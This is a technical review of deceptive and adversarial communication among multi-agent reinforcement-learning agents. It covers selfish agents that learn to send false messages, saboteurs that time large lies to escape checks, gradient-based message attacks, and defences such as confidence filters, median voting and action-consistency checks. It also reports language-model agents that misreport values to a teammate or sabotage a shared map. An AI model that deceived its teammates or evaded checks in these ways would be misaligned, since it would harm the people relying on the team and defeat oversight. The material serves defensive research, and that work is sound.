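A false message that would lead agents classifying an image to a wrong answer can send moving agents to the wrong place, and they can't get back the time they lose. In grid coverage, a simple example, several robots have to visit every free cell of a map as fast as they can. Each robot tracks only the cells it has visited itself, so it needs messages to know where the others have been. A robot that falsely reports visiting a cell may keep the others away from that cell, and one that hides its visits may send another on a wasted trip.

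In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained one robot without regard to the other robots' rewards, which gave it an incentive to send misleading messages. They did not instruct it to deceive or harm the team.

### A selfish agent joins a trained team

The honest agents train first. Each uses a neural network to turn its view of the grid into a message and sends it to the agents within range. A graph neural network combines the messages, which can travel over several links between agents, and a final network chooses a move. An agent earns one point whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. All the agents share the same networks, and training favours moves that raise any agent's reward, so they learn to help each other.

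Blumenkamp and Prorok then freeze these networks, replace one agent with a selfish one, and train only that agent. Its parameters *θ<sub>n</sub>* follow the gradient

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[A^n(s)\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\Big]$$

where *π<sup>j</sup>*(*a<sup>j</sup>* | *z*) is the probability that agent *j* makes move *a<sup>j</sup>* given everyone's observations *z*, and *A<sup>n</sup>*(*s*) is how much better than expected the selfish agent does from state *s*. The sum includes the honest agents' moves because these depend on the selfish agent's messages. If an honest agent turns away from an area and the selfish agent then earns more than expected, training makes it more likely to send messages that cause such turns. Calculating this gradient requires the honest agents' networks. Since there is also no filter to evade, the selfish agent is a naive adversary in the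 sense of Mitchell and colleagues.

There were three tasks. In coverage, six agents share a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which are obstacles. In split coverage, they start in the left half of the grid but earn points only in the right half, which they can reach only through a gap one cell wide. In path planning, 16 agents move around a small warehouse where no two can occupy the same cell, and each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal. The selfish agent trained for at least twice as many steps as the honest team had.

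The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 episodes. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the honest agents and the second for the selfish one.

| Task | Honest team | Honest team without messages | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent lying | After the honest agents retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
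| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Lying more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in coverage and path planning, and more than tripled it in split coverage. In every task, the honest agents earned less with a liar among them than an honest team earned without communication.

The lies barely change the agents' total reward in coverage and split coverage, but they cut it by more than half in path planning. In coverage, the six agents' rewards add up to about 339 when the selfish agent is silent and 332 when it lies. In split coverage, the total is 265 either way. Episodes in these two tasks last long enough for one efficient agent to visit every cell that earns points, so the lies mostly affect which agents get the points. In path planning, the total falls from about 438 to 171. The liar gains 20 points and the other fifteen agents lose 19 each, presumably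 because agents that misjudge each other's routes block each other.

### What the lies contain

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a network that reconstructs an agent's observation from its message, to find out what the agents were telling each other. They used only honest messages for training. The interpreter's average precision, which would be 1 for a perfect reconstruction, was 0.82 for honest agents and 0.29 for the selfish agent in coverage, 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning.

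Low precision could mean that the selfish agent's message was false or that it conveyed true information in a different code. But the honest agents had learned to read only the code that honest agents use, so the interpreter's reconstruction is probably close to what they understood. In coverage, the decoded messages marked the wrong cells as visited, and in path planning they gave a false goal.

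Another interpreter, trained on the output of the graph neural network, reconstructed each agent's belief about what the whole team had covered. When the selfish agent's messages were switched on, the maps reconstructed for the honest agents were false. This is fairly direct evidence that the lies worked by changing beliefs about the state, although it comes from example maps, not a count of the cells each agent got wrong.

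The selfish agent learned to lie only when it had something to gain. Blumenkamp and Prorok also tried a grid divided down the middle by a solid wall, with the selfish agent alone on one side and the honest agents on the other. The agents could still communicate, but the selfish agent's messages made no difference to anyone's reward.

Language models can behave similarly without training for the task. In an experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew the value of every cell on a map and reported values to a second agent, which chose cells first and could not check the reports. The first agent's instructions rewarded both the joint result and its own result. It mostly made small changes, such as reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which led the second agent to choose the inflated cells and leave the valuable ones. The small changes also kept the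 reports believable, although nobody had trained the agent to evade a filter.

### Retraining the honest agents

When the honest agents continued training alongside the liar, they recovered most of their losses (last column of the table). The liar then earned less than it had by staying silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralises the false messages.

That result holds for this liar, which did not adapt in response. They leave training both sides together to future work. When Xue and colleagues let an adversary resume learning against a frozen filter, much of the damage returned, and the same could happen here. Retraining also requires experience with the liar, which a team may not get before the lies do harm.

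### Confidence weights on the same grid

Mitchell and colleagues, including Blumenkamp and Prorok, returned to the coverage task later in 2020 to test their Gaussian-process filter, which doesn't need prior experience with the liar to set its confidence weights. Six agents again cover a 24-by-24-cell grid, and each sees the 16-by-16-cell area around it.

The robots have to learn to move and communicate before the filter has any data to model. The researchers therefore trained a first team, collected its observations and used them to train the auto-encoder and the Gaussian process. They then trained a new team from scratch with that auto-encoder fixed. Each robot's own observation also goes directly to the network that chooses its move, so the robot doesn't depend on the compressed version.

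The table shows the percentage of the free area covered after 58 steps, when six perfect agents could have finished, and after 345 steps, when one perfect agent could have.

| Team and defence | Total, 58 steps | Each honest agent, 58 steps | Liar, 58 steps | Each honest agent, 345 steps | Liar, 345 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no filter | 71.9 | 12.0 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Honest, confidence weights | 70.4 | 11.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
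| Honest, median | 50.9 | 8.5 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Honest, no communication | 45.9 | 7.6 | – | 16.3 | – |
| Naive liar, no filter | 44.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 43.1 |
| Naive liar, confidence weights | 64.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Omniscient liar, weights switched off | 52.6 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 12.5 | 34.7 |
| Omniscient liar, confidence weights | 56.5 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.4 | 31.0 |
| Liar trained against the median, median | 55.9 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 |

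Communication raises an honest team's coverage after 58 steps from 45.9% to 71.9%. One naive liar cuts it to 44.5%, which removes about all of the benefit. A team that moves at random but favours unvisited cells covers 44.7%. The honest agents are worse off than these totals show, because each covers 5.8% of the area, compared with 7.6% when nobody communicates.

The liar mostly delays coverage. By step 345, a team with the naive liar has covered about 93% of the area, compared with 98% for an honest team. This delay would matter much more to a search party with 58 steps to find someone than to a team vacuuming a floor overnight.

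With confidence weights, the team with the naive liar covers 64.9% after 58 steps. The filter lowers an honest team's coverage by at most 1.5 points, which may be noise. Against the omniscient liar, which trained with the filter on, the team covers 56.5%. Switching the filter off for the same liar lowers this to 52.6%. Under the worst attack in the experiment, the team covers 12 points more than it would without a defence. About 8 of these points come from the liar's switch to milder messages and 4 from the lower weights. The weights contribute more to the protection here than in the image task, where nearly all of it came from milder attacks.

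There are reasons to think a better omniscient liar exists. Mitchell and colleagues trained only one. During its training, the filter compared messages from all the agents, even those out of range, which made lying harder than in the test. They also penalised the liar for straying too far from its honest message.

### Why the median hurts an honest team

The median's guarantee against a single liar assumes that everyone reports on the same quantity. Mitchell and colleagues tested the median on this task as an alternative to confidence weights, replacing the sum of neighbours' messages with their entry-by-entry median. With no liar present, the team's coverage after 58 steps fell from 71.9% to 50.9%, a loss of about four fifths of the benefit of communicating.

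Suppose five neighbours each send a 1 for a cell they have visited and a 0 for one they haven't. If only one of them has visited a cell, the sum is 1 but the median is 0, because the median discards the only report of the visit as an outlier. Real messages are learned codes rather than lists of cells, but the problem is the same, because robots in different places are useful to each other precisely when their messages differ.

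Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the honest team had learned to interpret sums, and the researchers switched to the median without retraining it. A team trained with the median from the start might do better, though it would still have trouble passing on what only one agent has seen.

The median resists lies. Each honest agent covers 8.5% of the area in an honest team that uses it and 8.4% when the team includes a liar trained against it. Total coverage rises to 55.9% with the liar, because it gathers cells greedily. Confidence weights achieve almost the same total, 56.5%, against their own omniscient liar, though after 345 steps the honest agents do slightly better with the median. The advantages of confidence weights are therefore that they barely reduce an honest team's coverage and work well against liars that don't know about them. This experiment gives little reason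 to prefer either method against a liar that knows the defence.

### Lies and unhelpful behaviour

A selfish agent can also harm the team by doing less of the shared work. The silent agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment makes it possible to separate this harm from the harm done by lying. In coverage, each honest agent loses 8.5 points when a silent selfish agent replaces an honest one, and another 13.0 when that agent starts lying. False messages thus account for about 60% of the loss. The share is 70% in split coverage and 95% in path planning.

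A silent agent also withholds true information, so this comparison might attribute some of the harm done by the agent's silence to its conduct. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, checked for this with the same code and a smaller team. When they made the selfish agent send true messages, the honest agents did about as well as when it sent none. Piazza and Behzadan also attribute most of the loss to false messages.

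In the experiment with confidence weights, the naive liar covers 15.7% of the area in 58 steps when there is no filter, more than an honest agent's 12.0%. The five honest agents together cover 29% instead of 60%. The whole loss therefore comes from the liar's effect on the others. With the filter on, the honest agents cover 56.5%, 2 points less than five agents cover in an honest team with the same filter. The liar covers 3.1 points less than an honest agent would. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the liar's own poor performance, which no message filter can fix.

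The filter also changes whether lying benefits the liar. After 345 steps, the naive liar has covered 13.6% of the area, less than the 16.4% it could expect as an honest member of the team. The omniscient liar has covered 31.0%, nearly twice an honest agent's share, so a selfish agent that knows about the filter still has a good reason to lie.

### Checking messages against actions

Mitchell and colleagues had proposed comparing an agent's messages with its actions, and Piazza and Behzadan built a defence that does this. Each agent sends its observation in readable form, and a receiver asks what it would do in the sender's place. If *o* is the reported observation and *a* the sender's next move, the move counts as consistent when

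$$\max_{a'} A(o, a') - A(o, a) \le \rho$$

where *A* is the receiver's own estimate of how good each move is and *ρ* is a tolerance. Trust in every agent starts at 1 and then rises or falls with its record of consistent and inconsistent moves. The method requires no further training, but it does require all the honest agents to share a policy, or at least to know each other's.

The action-based defence did about as well as a message filter trained on the team's normal messages. Piazza and Behzadan then retrained the honest agents alongside the liar. This changed the honest agents' messages enough that the filter began to reject them, while the action-based defence kept working. Retraining the agents can therefore undermine a filter unless the filter is retrained too. The filter in this test only limited message size, so the result does not show how much retraining would affect the Gaussian-process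 version, which also learns what normal messages look like.

The action-based defence distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the liar. In a task where agents depend on each other's reports, this causes harm similar to taking the median.

### What a saboteur could do differently

A selfish liar and its team both aim to visit cells. If the liar falsely reports an area as covered, it benefits only by going there and covering the area itself. A saboteur could make the same report and leave the area uncovered, and the team might never find out. The nearly complete coverage after 345 steps therefore doesn't show how much a saboteur would leave uncovered. Unlike the selfish agent, a saboteur would also have a reason to lie to robots on the other side of the wall in Blumenkamp and Prorok's divided grid.

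A saboteur could probably also evade the check on actions more easily than a selfish agent could. It could invent an observation and then make the move that an honest agent would make after seeing it. This would not hurt the saboteur, but a selfish agent would often have to give up points to make the move that fits its lie.

Some studies consider attackers with no stake in the task. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, use black-box attacks against learned team policies. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, study a saboteur in a task similar to grid coverage. Four robots measure a value between 0 and 100 in every cell of a 6 by 6 grid and share the results in a common map. One robot tries to make the map as wrong as possible. The others can measure a cell again to check a report, but each has only 14 measurements, about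 nine of which go to covering the grid.

The saboteur knows the communication graph and the rules that trigger an alarm, but not which of its reports the others will check. Anand and Pappas limit it to a chosen number of extra alarms, on average, and bound the damage it can do within that limit. Let *q* be the probability that a neighbour checks a given report. A lie of the full size *V* survives with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise almost always sets off an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the damage per extra alarm is roughly

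$$\frac{V(1-q)}{0.95\,q}$$

With *V* = 100, this is about 195 when the others check 35% of reports and 45 when they check 70%. A saboteur in this range does best by reporting honestly most of the time and telling a few enormous lies where a check is least likely. Small lies are better only when *q* exceeds about 0.89.

Seeing an honest observation helps the saboteur surprisingly little. If it sees a neighbour's measurement of a cell before reporting its own, it can report a value as far from that measurement as possible without setting off an alarm. With the noise in this experiment, that difference is about 7, which moves the average of the two reports by between 3 and 4. Knowing when the neighbours have run out of measurements is much more useful. The saboteur can see this on the shared map, and can then lie as much as it likes without risk. Anand and Pappas suggest setting a deadline for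 new reports and holding back some measurements to check them afterwards, but they did not test this.

The experiments allowed the saboteur between 0.25 and 2 extra alarms. Against robots following a fixed script, it added a total error of 63 to 278 to the map, always below the bound. Robots controlled by a language model checked more often and kept the error between 20 and 99. The saboteur sometimes caused more alarms than it had planned for. When the bound is calculated from the alarms it actually caused, the error stayed within the bound in all but one case, where the error was 59 and the bound was 55, a difference well within sampling error.

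A language model in the saboteur's role also chose large lies, but it told about twelve per episode regardless of its alarm limit. It caused ten or more extra alarms each time and did about as much damage as the scripted saboteur did with one or two extra alarms.

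## Trained communicating agents and voting over subsets of messages

Anand and Pappas's robots could check an entry on their shared map by measuring the cell again, but many trained agents have no such map. Instead, a neural network takes in the agent's own observation and its neighbours' messages and outputs an action. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how changing a message would change the action. Any belief about the state is internal to the network and the defender can't read it, so the damage is visible only in the agent's actions and lost reward.

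### Choosing the victim, the messages and the moment

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) gives an attacker full knowledge of the agents' networks and lets it alter messages on their way to one agent at a time. The attacker can move each message by a distance of at most 1. To avoid detection, it also tries to alter few messages at few moments, so it has to choose both well.

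The agents use *Q-learning*. For each available action, the network estimates the total reward that would follow, called the action's *Q-value*, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. The attacker writes its goal as a loss *L*, a number that depends on the Q-values, and calculates how strongly each entry of each message affects it. The message from agent *j* to agent *i* gets the score

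$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L(o_i)}{\partial m_{j,k}} \right|$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is everything agent *i* takes in and *m<sub>j,k</sub>* is entry *k* of the message. A high score means that a small change to the message moves the loss a long way. The attacker alters the highest-scoring messages, picks the agent whose top messages have the largest total, and strikes only when that total passes a threshold.

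The usual goal is to make the victim take any action other than the one it would have taken. Standen and colleagues add two alternatives. One pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and the other pushes it towards all inferior actions, more strongly for worse ones.

### A changed action may cost nothing

If a robot's destination is up and to the right, it can go up first or right first and arrive at the same time. An attacker that swaps the two moves changes the robot's action without delaying its arrival.

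This happened in a simulated road junction with up to five cars. Each car sees only its surroundings, shares its full observation with the others, and can either stop or go. The team loses 10 points per collision and a little for every step the cars spend on the road. The table compares attacks that occurred in about three quarters of the steps and used different rules to choose the victim and the timing.

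| Rule for choosing victim and moment | Attacked steps in which the action changed | Team reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | −1.33 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | 100% | −1.48 | 0.01 |
| Highest Q-value | 92% | −3.65 | 0.20 |
| Gap between highest and lowest Q-value | 54% | −16.64 | 1.48 |
| Message scores, aiming for the worst action | 63% | −18.3 | 1.64 |

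The ratio-based attack changed the victim's action every time but caused no extra collisions, presumably because it targeted cars for which stopping or going made little difference. The gap-based attack, which strikes when the car's own estimates indicate that its choice matters, succeeded only about half the time but did far more harm.

The choice of goal had a large effect at a bigger junction, with up to 20 cars and four crossings. With attacks in about a quarter of the steps, the usual goal lowered the reward only from −28.2 to −31.1, while the weighted goal lowered it to −169.8. Since a car has only two actions, both goals amount to the same change, so the difference probably comes from timing. Under the usual goal, the formula gives high scores to cars that are nearly indifferent between stopping and going. Under the weighted goal, it gives high scores to cars that are sure. The choice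 of messages mattered much less. When the attacker kept the weighted goal but picked messages at random, the reward was still −164.2.

Standen and colleagues tested 30 scenarios, combining five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack rates. They report in a summary of the work that their methods did the most damage in half of the scenarios, averaging 42% more than earlier attacks in those scenarios. Existing attacks did more damage in several of the others. Picking messages by score was at least as damaging as picking them at random in 29 of the 30.

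Teams that had learned their own short messages lost much less than teams that shared full observations. In one predator-and-prey task, the new attacks cut the reward from 35.6 to 17.1 when the agents shared observations, but only from 35.5 to 29.7 when they used learned messages. At the small junction, learned messages kept collisions at about zero. These results are weak evidence about lying, however, because the learned code has only four valid messages, each at least 2 away from the next, and the attacker can move a message by no more than 1. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver that rounds each message to the nearest valid one would undo any change smaller than 1. The attacker would then have to substitute another valid message, which a dishonest agent can do anyway.

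Some attacks helped the agents. In a navigation task, altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the average reward from 1.56 to about 2. The method assumes that the agents' Q-values are accurate, but if they had been, changing the agents' actions could not have improved the result.

### How much does full knowledge add?

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies attackers that, unlike an omniscient adversary, know very little. They alter the agents' own observations instead of their messages. One attacker records what the agents observe but never sees their actions or networks. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others', then makes small changes to the observations that maximize the prediction error. Two agents chasing one target might then see it in different places and fail to trap it. Recordings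 from 1,000 steps were enough to train an effective attack.

A second attacker cannot read anything. It adds a fixed pattern of equal increases and decreases to each agent's observation. It chooses patterns that are orthogonal to one another, so the errors push different agents in unrelated directions.

The attacker that reads observations performed nearly as well in two StarCraft combat tasks as one with full access to the agents' networks. In a food-gathering task, it made episodes up to 286% longer, which total reward can fail to reflect. It was less effective in tasks where the agents' views hardly overlapped, because one agent's view was little help in predicting another's, and the attacker that reads nothing often matched or beat it there.

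These results suggest that full knowledge sometimes adds little, but they probably understate its value to an attacker. The fully informed attacker in this comparison tried only to make the best action less likely, an objective that had almost no effect at the larger junction. An attack with a better objective might have done more damage. The agents also had no defence, whereas in the experiments with Gaussian-process filters, the omniscient adversary was much more harmful than the others because it knew the defence.

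### Deciding many times from a few messages

Sun and colleagues designed a defence, the *Ablated Message Ensemble*, that does not depend on what the attacker knows. "Ablated" means the agent leaves out some messages.

At every training step, the agent randomly draws *k* of the messages it receives and chooses an action from those and its own history, so it learns to act sensibly on a small share of the information. Training involves no attacker and works with any standard reinforcement-learning method.

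Once deployed, the agent forms every subset of *k* messages and runs the same network on each, producing one recommended action per subset. If the actions are separate options, such as stop and go, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component. With nine messages and *k* = 2, this requires 36 runs of one small network.

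The reports 8, 9, 11, 12 and 60 from the earlier averaging example show why the size of the subsets matters. Suppose the agent's action is the average of the messages it reads. Of the ten possible pairs, six leave out the liar's 60 and average between 8.5 and 11.5, and the other four average between 34 and 36. The median of the ten averages is 11, and it stays at 11 however large the liar's report is. Of the ten possible groups of three, only four leave out the liar, so the median of their ten averages is 26 and rises without limit as the liar's report grows.

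### Counting the clean subsets

Suppose an agent receives *n* messages, of which up to *C* are false. A subset is *clean* if all its messages are honest. The median is safe if the clean subsets form a majority:

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

The right-hand bracket counts the ways to choose *k* messages from *n*, and the left-hand one counts the ways to choose them from the honest messages alone. If two of eight messages are false, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages, which is a bare majority, but only 20 of the 56 groups of three do.

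Drawing one message at a time gives the same numbers. The first draw is honest with probability 6/8. If the earlier draws were honest, the second is honest with probability 5/7 and the third with probability 4/6. The probability that all the drawn messages are honest is therefore 15/28 for two draws and 20/56 for three, and it falls as the subset grows because each added message may be a lie.

If the agent has many neighbours and a share *p* of them lie, the share of *k*-message subsets that contain no false messages is roughly (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This stays above one half for subsets of up to six messages if 10% of neighbours lie, up to two if 25% lie, and only one if 40% lie. The maximum subset size does not grow with the team, so an agent with 1,000 neighbours, of whom 100 may be lying, still has to decide from at most six messages at a time. Sun and colleagues describe the method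 as withstanding any number of false messages below half, but that is true only for *k* = 1. With pairs, the method withstands up to about 29% false messages in a large team.

The majority vote needs a stricter condition. The attacker may control the vote of every subset that contains a false message, so the winning action must have more votes than there are such subsets. This guarantees that at least one clean subset voted for it. The table applies this condition to eight messages, two of them false.

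| Messages per subset | Subsets | With a false message | Clean | Clean votes that must agree to guarantee this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 36 | 20 | 37, which is impossible |

With pairs, all but one of the clean subsets must recommend the same action, while with single messages only half of the clean messages must agree. A team that mostly chooses between discrete actions may therefore be safer with *k* = 1, even though the median allows *k* = 2. The agent can check the vote count at every step, but it has to assume a value for *C*.

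Sun and colleagues stress that the agent can be safe even when the winner does not meet the condition, because the condition allows for liars that coordinate every vote, and real attackers are usually not omniscient. A defence against an omniscient adversary, however, should plan for that coordination.

When there are too many subsets to run, the agent can use a random sample, but then it is only safe with some probability, which falls quickly when the majority is narrow. With eight messages, two liars and *k* = 2, leaving out two of the 28 pairs at random lowers the guaranteed probability for the median from 100% to 72%, because there is a 28% chance that both omitted pairs are clean, which leaves 13 clean pairs against 13 others. Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier image-recognition method because its probability of staying safe shrinks over a long series of decisions. The sampled version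 of their own method has the same weakness in theory, although in their tests even one random pair per decision did much better under attack than no defence.

### What the guarantee promises about actions

An action that passes the vote-count check is one the agent could have chosen from some set of honest messages, but not necessarily the one that most honest messages favour. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean pairs recommend braking and two recommend driving on. If the liars add their 13 votes to those two, driving on wins by 15 to 13 and passes the check, which requires more than 13 votes.

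The median has a similar guarantee. Each component of the action lies between the lowest and highest values obtained from clean subsets. If clean subsets give speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably fine too. But if some clean subsets lead to passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median action may be to steer straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action inside the range can be unsafe.

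### From safe actions to long-run reward

If the winning action passes the check at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least the lowest total it could have earned, without an attack, by acting on one random subset at each step. This minimum may be far below the average total without an attack, so Sun and colleagues' conclusion that false messages cannot lower the reward is too strong. An agent that draws subsets at random will rarely follow the occasional pair of messages that recommends driving on, but attackers can make the agent follow such a pair whenever one exists.

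They suggest estimating the floor by running the agent without an attack. However, a 200-step episode with 28 pairs at each step allows 28<sup>200</sup> sequences of choices, so ordinary test runs are unlikely to find the worst one.

For numerical actions, the guarantee is

$$\min_{\nu} \tilde{V}_{\nu}(s) \ge \hat{V}(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the expected total reward from state *s* under the worst attack *ν*, and *V̂*(*s*) is the expected total reward for an agent that acts on random subsets of messages with no attack. *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total reward, and *γ* is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. *ε<sub>R</sub>* is the most that the immediate reward can differ between two actions in the clean range, and *ε<sub>P</sub>* is the most that the next-state probabilities can differ between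 two such actions, with the differences summed over all states.

This bound is very loose for long tasks. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and *γ* is 0.99, so no total can exceed 100. If *ε<sub>R</sub>* and *ε<sub>P</sub>* are both 0.01, the fraction equals (0.01 + 0.99) / 0.01, or 100. The bound is then uninformative, even though the clean recommendations are almost interchangeable at every step. It is useful only when the recommendations are nearly identical or the task is short, so evidence for good long-run performance has to come from experiments.

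### Tests against attackers that learn

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on three tasks. In the first, nine agents search for food of their own colour while avoiding poison, and tell each other where they have seen it. They lose half a point for every step they still have food to find. In the second, ten distributors stock three products and share the demand they observe from their own customers. In the third, nine agents move around an image of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages to identify it from patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

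In each task, one attack adapts to the victim. In the food and stock tasks, the attacker learns by trial and error which messages most reduce the victim's reward, and in the digit task it trains a new message generator. The attacker bases its messages on its own observations.

The defended agents used *k* = 2. With one or two false messages, they earned about as much in the food and stock tasks as with none. Undefended agents lost heavily and sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applies, since only 10 of the 28 possible pairs of eight messages contain no false message. The defended agents still did better than the others. In the digit task, they stayed accurate even when random noise replaced six of the eight messages, probably because random messages do not all lead to the same wrong answer.

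The adaptive attacker is strong but not omniscient, because it doesn't see the honest messages. An attacker that did could work out which pairs disagreed and change the result where the vote was close. The experiments don't test such an attacker, although the proof covers it.

The proof also counts every false message the agent is using, however old. Agents in the food task remember the latest message from each neighbour, so an attacker that altered different neighbours' messages at different times could fill this memory with more than *C* false reports without ever altering more than *C* at once. In the digit task, an agent's messages depend partly on those it has received, so an honest agent may pass on false information. The receiver would then have more misleading messages than the proof allows for.

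### An only witness looks like a liar

Voting works when honest messages contain overlapping information, so that most small subsets lead to similar decisions. It suits the stock task well because all the distributors sample the same pattern of demand. It works less well when a decision depends on information that only one neighbour has.

With *n* messages and subsets of size *k*, any one message appears in a fraction *k*/*n* of the subsets. The agent needs *k*/*n* to be below one half to outvote a single liar in the median, but it then outvotes a single honest witness too. If one neighbour out of eight has seen the food and the agent uses pairs, only seven of the 28 pairs include that neighbour's message. The same difficulty made the median perform so poorly in grid coverage, and a better network will not remove it, because the rule treats all neighbours alike.

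The witness can still win a majority vote if the uninformed pairs scatter their votes over many directions, which may help explain the good results in the food task. But seven votes would fall short of the 14 that the guarantee requires, and two liars with 13 votes could overrule them. If every clean pair with at least one witness votes correctly, the vote is certain to beat two liars only when at least four of the six honest neighbours have seen the food. With *k* = 1, three are enough.

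Small subsets also lower performance when every agent is honest. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reward without an attack rose with *k* because each decision drew on more information. Setting *k* to the full number of messages removes the defence. They recommend the largest *k* that keeps the clean subsets in the majority.

They also suggest identifying some liars first. The agent computes the action it would take on each message alone and measures how far that action is from the median. In a test with two attackers and six honest agents, the attackers' messages stood out clearly. In a team of 30 with three liars, removing one liar would raise the largest safe *k* from five to eight. But this test, too, would flag an honest agent with unique information, and a liar that knew about the test could aim for a smaller distance.

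### Repairing messages

The message filter of Xue and colleagues estimates what a suspicious message would have been if honest, whereas a vote only limits the message's influence. The filter also helped outside the predator game described earlier. At a simulated road junction, an attack cut the team's success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On a harder map, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and recovered to 93.2%, but the margins of error there are 7 to 8 percentage points, so the recovery is less certain.

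The filter must both identify suspicious messages and repair them. Performance stayed poor when the researchers replaced the repaired messages with random ones, or repaired a randomly chosen agent's message instead of a suspicious one.

Repairing messages can work even where voting has no guarantee. Xue and colleagues ran StarCraft battles in which two agents in a team of four were attackers. Each honest agent received three messages, two of them false, so no subset size *k* makes most subsets clean. The filter still restored cooperation, though it took much longer to train. Training against a changing mixture of attackers raised the expected return by a further 2% in one battle and 8% in the other.

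The filter can do this because it is trained on labels showing which messages are false, along with the honest messages they replaced. A vote needs no such training data. Relying on examples also leaves the filter vulnerable to an attacker that keeps learning, as happened in the predator game. A designer who expects most senders to lie has little choice but to use something like repair, which comes with no guarantee.

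### Training with attackers

Another option is to train the agents under attack. Sun and colleagues tried this by alternately training the agent and the attacker, but the resulting agents were no more robust than those trained ordinarily. They suggest this was because there were too many agents, the agent could not know which messages would be false, and the false messages could differ too much from the true ones.

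Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, had more success in a different setting. Their method, MA3C, allows an attack on every message at once but limits the size of each change. A team of ten has 90 one-way links, too many for one attacker to learn to control easily, so MA3C splits the attack among ten virtual attackers, one for each sender, which cooperate to lower the team's reward.

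MA3C trains a diverse population of such attack teams, because an agent trained against a single attacker may learn to resist only that attacker. The agents and attackers train in turn. On four kinds of task, including StarCraft battles and road junctions, the agents were at least as robust as those from competing methods and handled unfamiliar attacks at least as well.

The limit on how much each message can change probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Yuan and colleagues impose it because they consider robustness almost impossible when every message can change without bound. MA3C therefore protects against small changes to every message, whereas the Ablated Message Ensemble protects against arbitrary changes to a few. A neighbour that invents an observation is closer to the second case. Like MA3C, *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*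 (2023) does not assume that only a few messages are false, but it differs in training agents to act on guaranteed lower bounds.

During training, an attacker could also block the most important messages at each step instead of altering them. The team would have to learn to spread its information over more links, which should make any single false message less damaging. Spreading the information would also create the overlap between messages that voting requires.

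### Paying agents to depend less on messages

*Power regularisation* limits the damage from a false message before anyone tries to detect it. "Power" is the influence that one agent has over another, and training penalises an agent for giving its neighbours' messages too much power. In one simple form, the penalty is *λ* times the reward that the agent would lose under the worst possible messages.

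Suppose a policy that follows messages earns 10 when they are honest and 2 when they are as harmful as possible, while a policy that ignores them always earns 7. With the penalty, following messages is worth 10 − 8*λ*, so the agent should ignore them when *λ* exceeds 0.375. It would decide the same way if it believed the messages were as harmful as possible with probability *λ* and honest otherwise, so choosing *λ* in this version amounts to guessing how often the neighbours will lie.

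The method does not need an honest majority, since an agent that ignores every message can't be misled by any of them. But the method loses part of the benefit of communicating even when everyone is honest, and the agent in this example would lose three of its ten points. An intermediate policy might do better, for example by using messages only for decisions where a wrong choice does little harm.

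## Connected vehicles that share sensor data

Voting limits the influence of a false message but does not check whether the message is true. Connected vehicles can also look for contradictions, because their messages describe a physical scene, where a patch of road cannot be both empty and occupied. In *collaborative perception*, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect cars and pedestrians hidden from its own sensors. The sensor is usually *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points about ten times a second. A vehicle that sends false data can try to make others detect a car that does not exist, miss a real one, or misjudge a car's position.

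### Points, features or objects

Vehicles can share their data in three formats, which give a liar different options.

| Format | What a liar can do | What a receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar points | Add, move or delete points, within the limits of a real sensor | Point density, laser angles, and whether solid objects block the lasers |
| Learned features | Change the numbers almost freely | Whether the values are in the normal range, and which objects they produce when decoded alone |
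| Detected objects | Add, move or leave out a box | Whether the box fits what other vehicles see |

The features are the intermediate output of an object-detection network, arranged as a map seen from above. They take less bandwidth than point clouds and keep more detail than bounding boxes, so most of the research concerns them.

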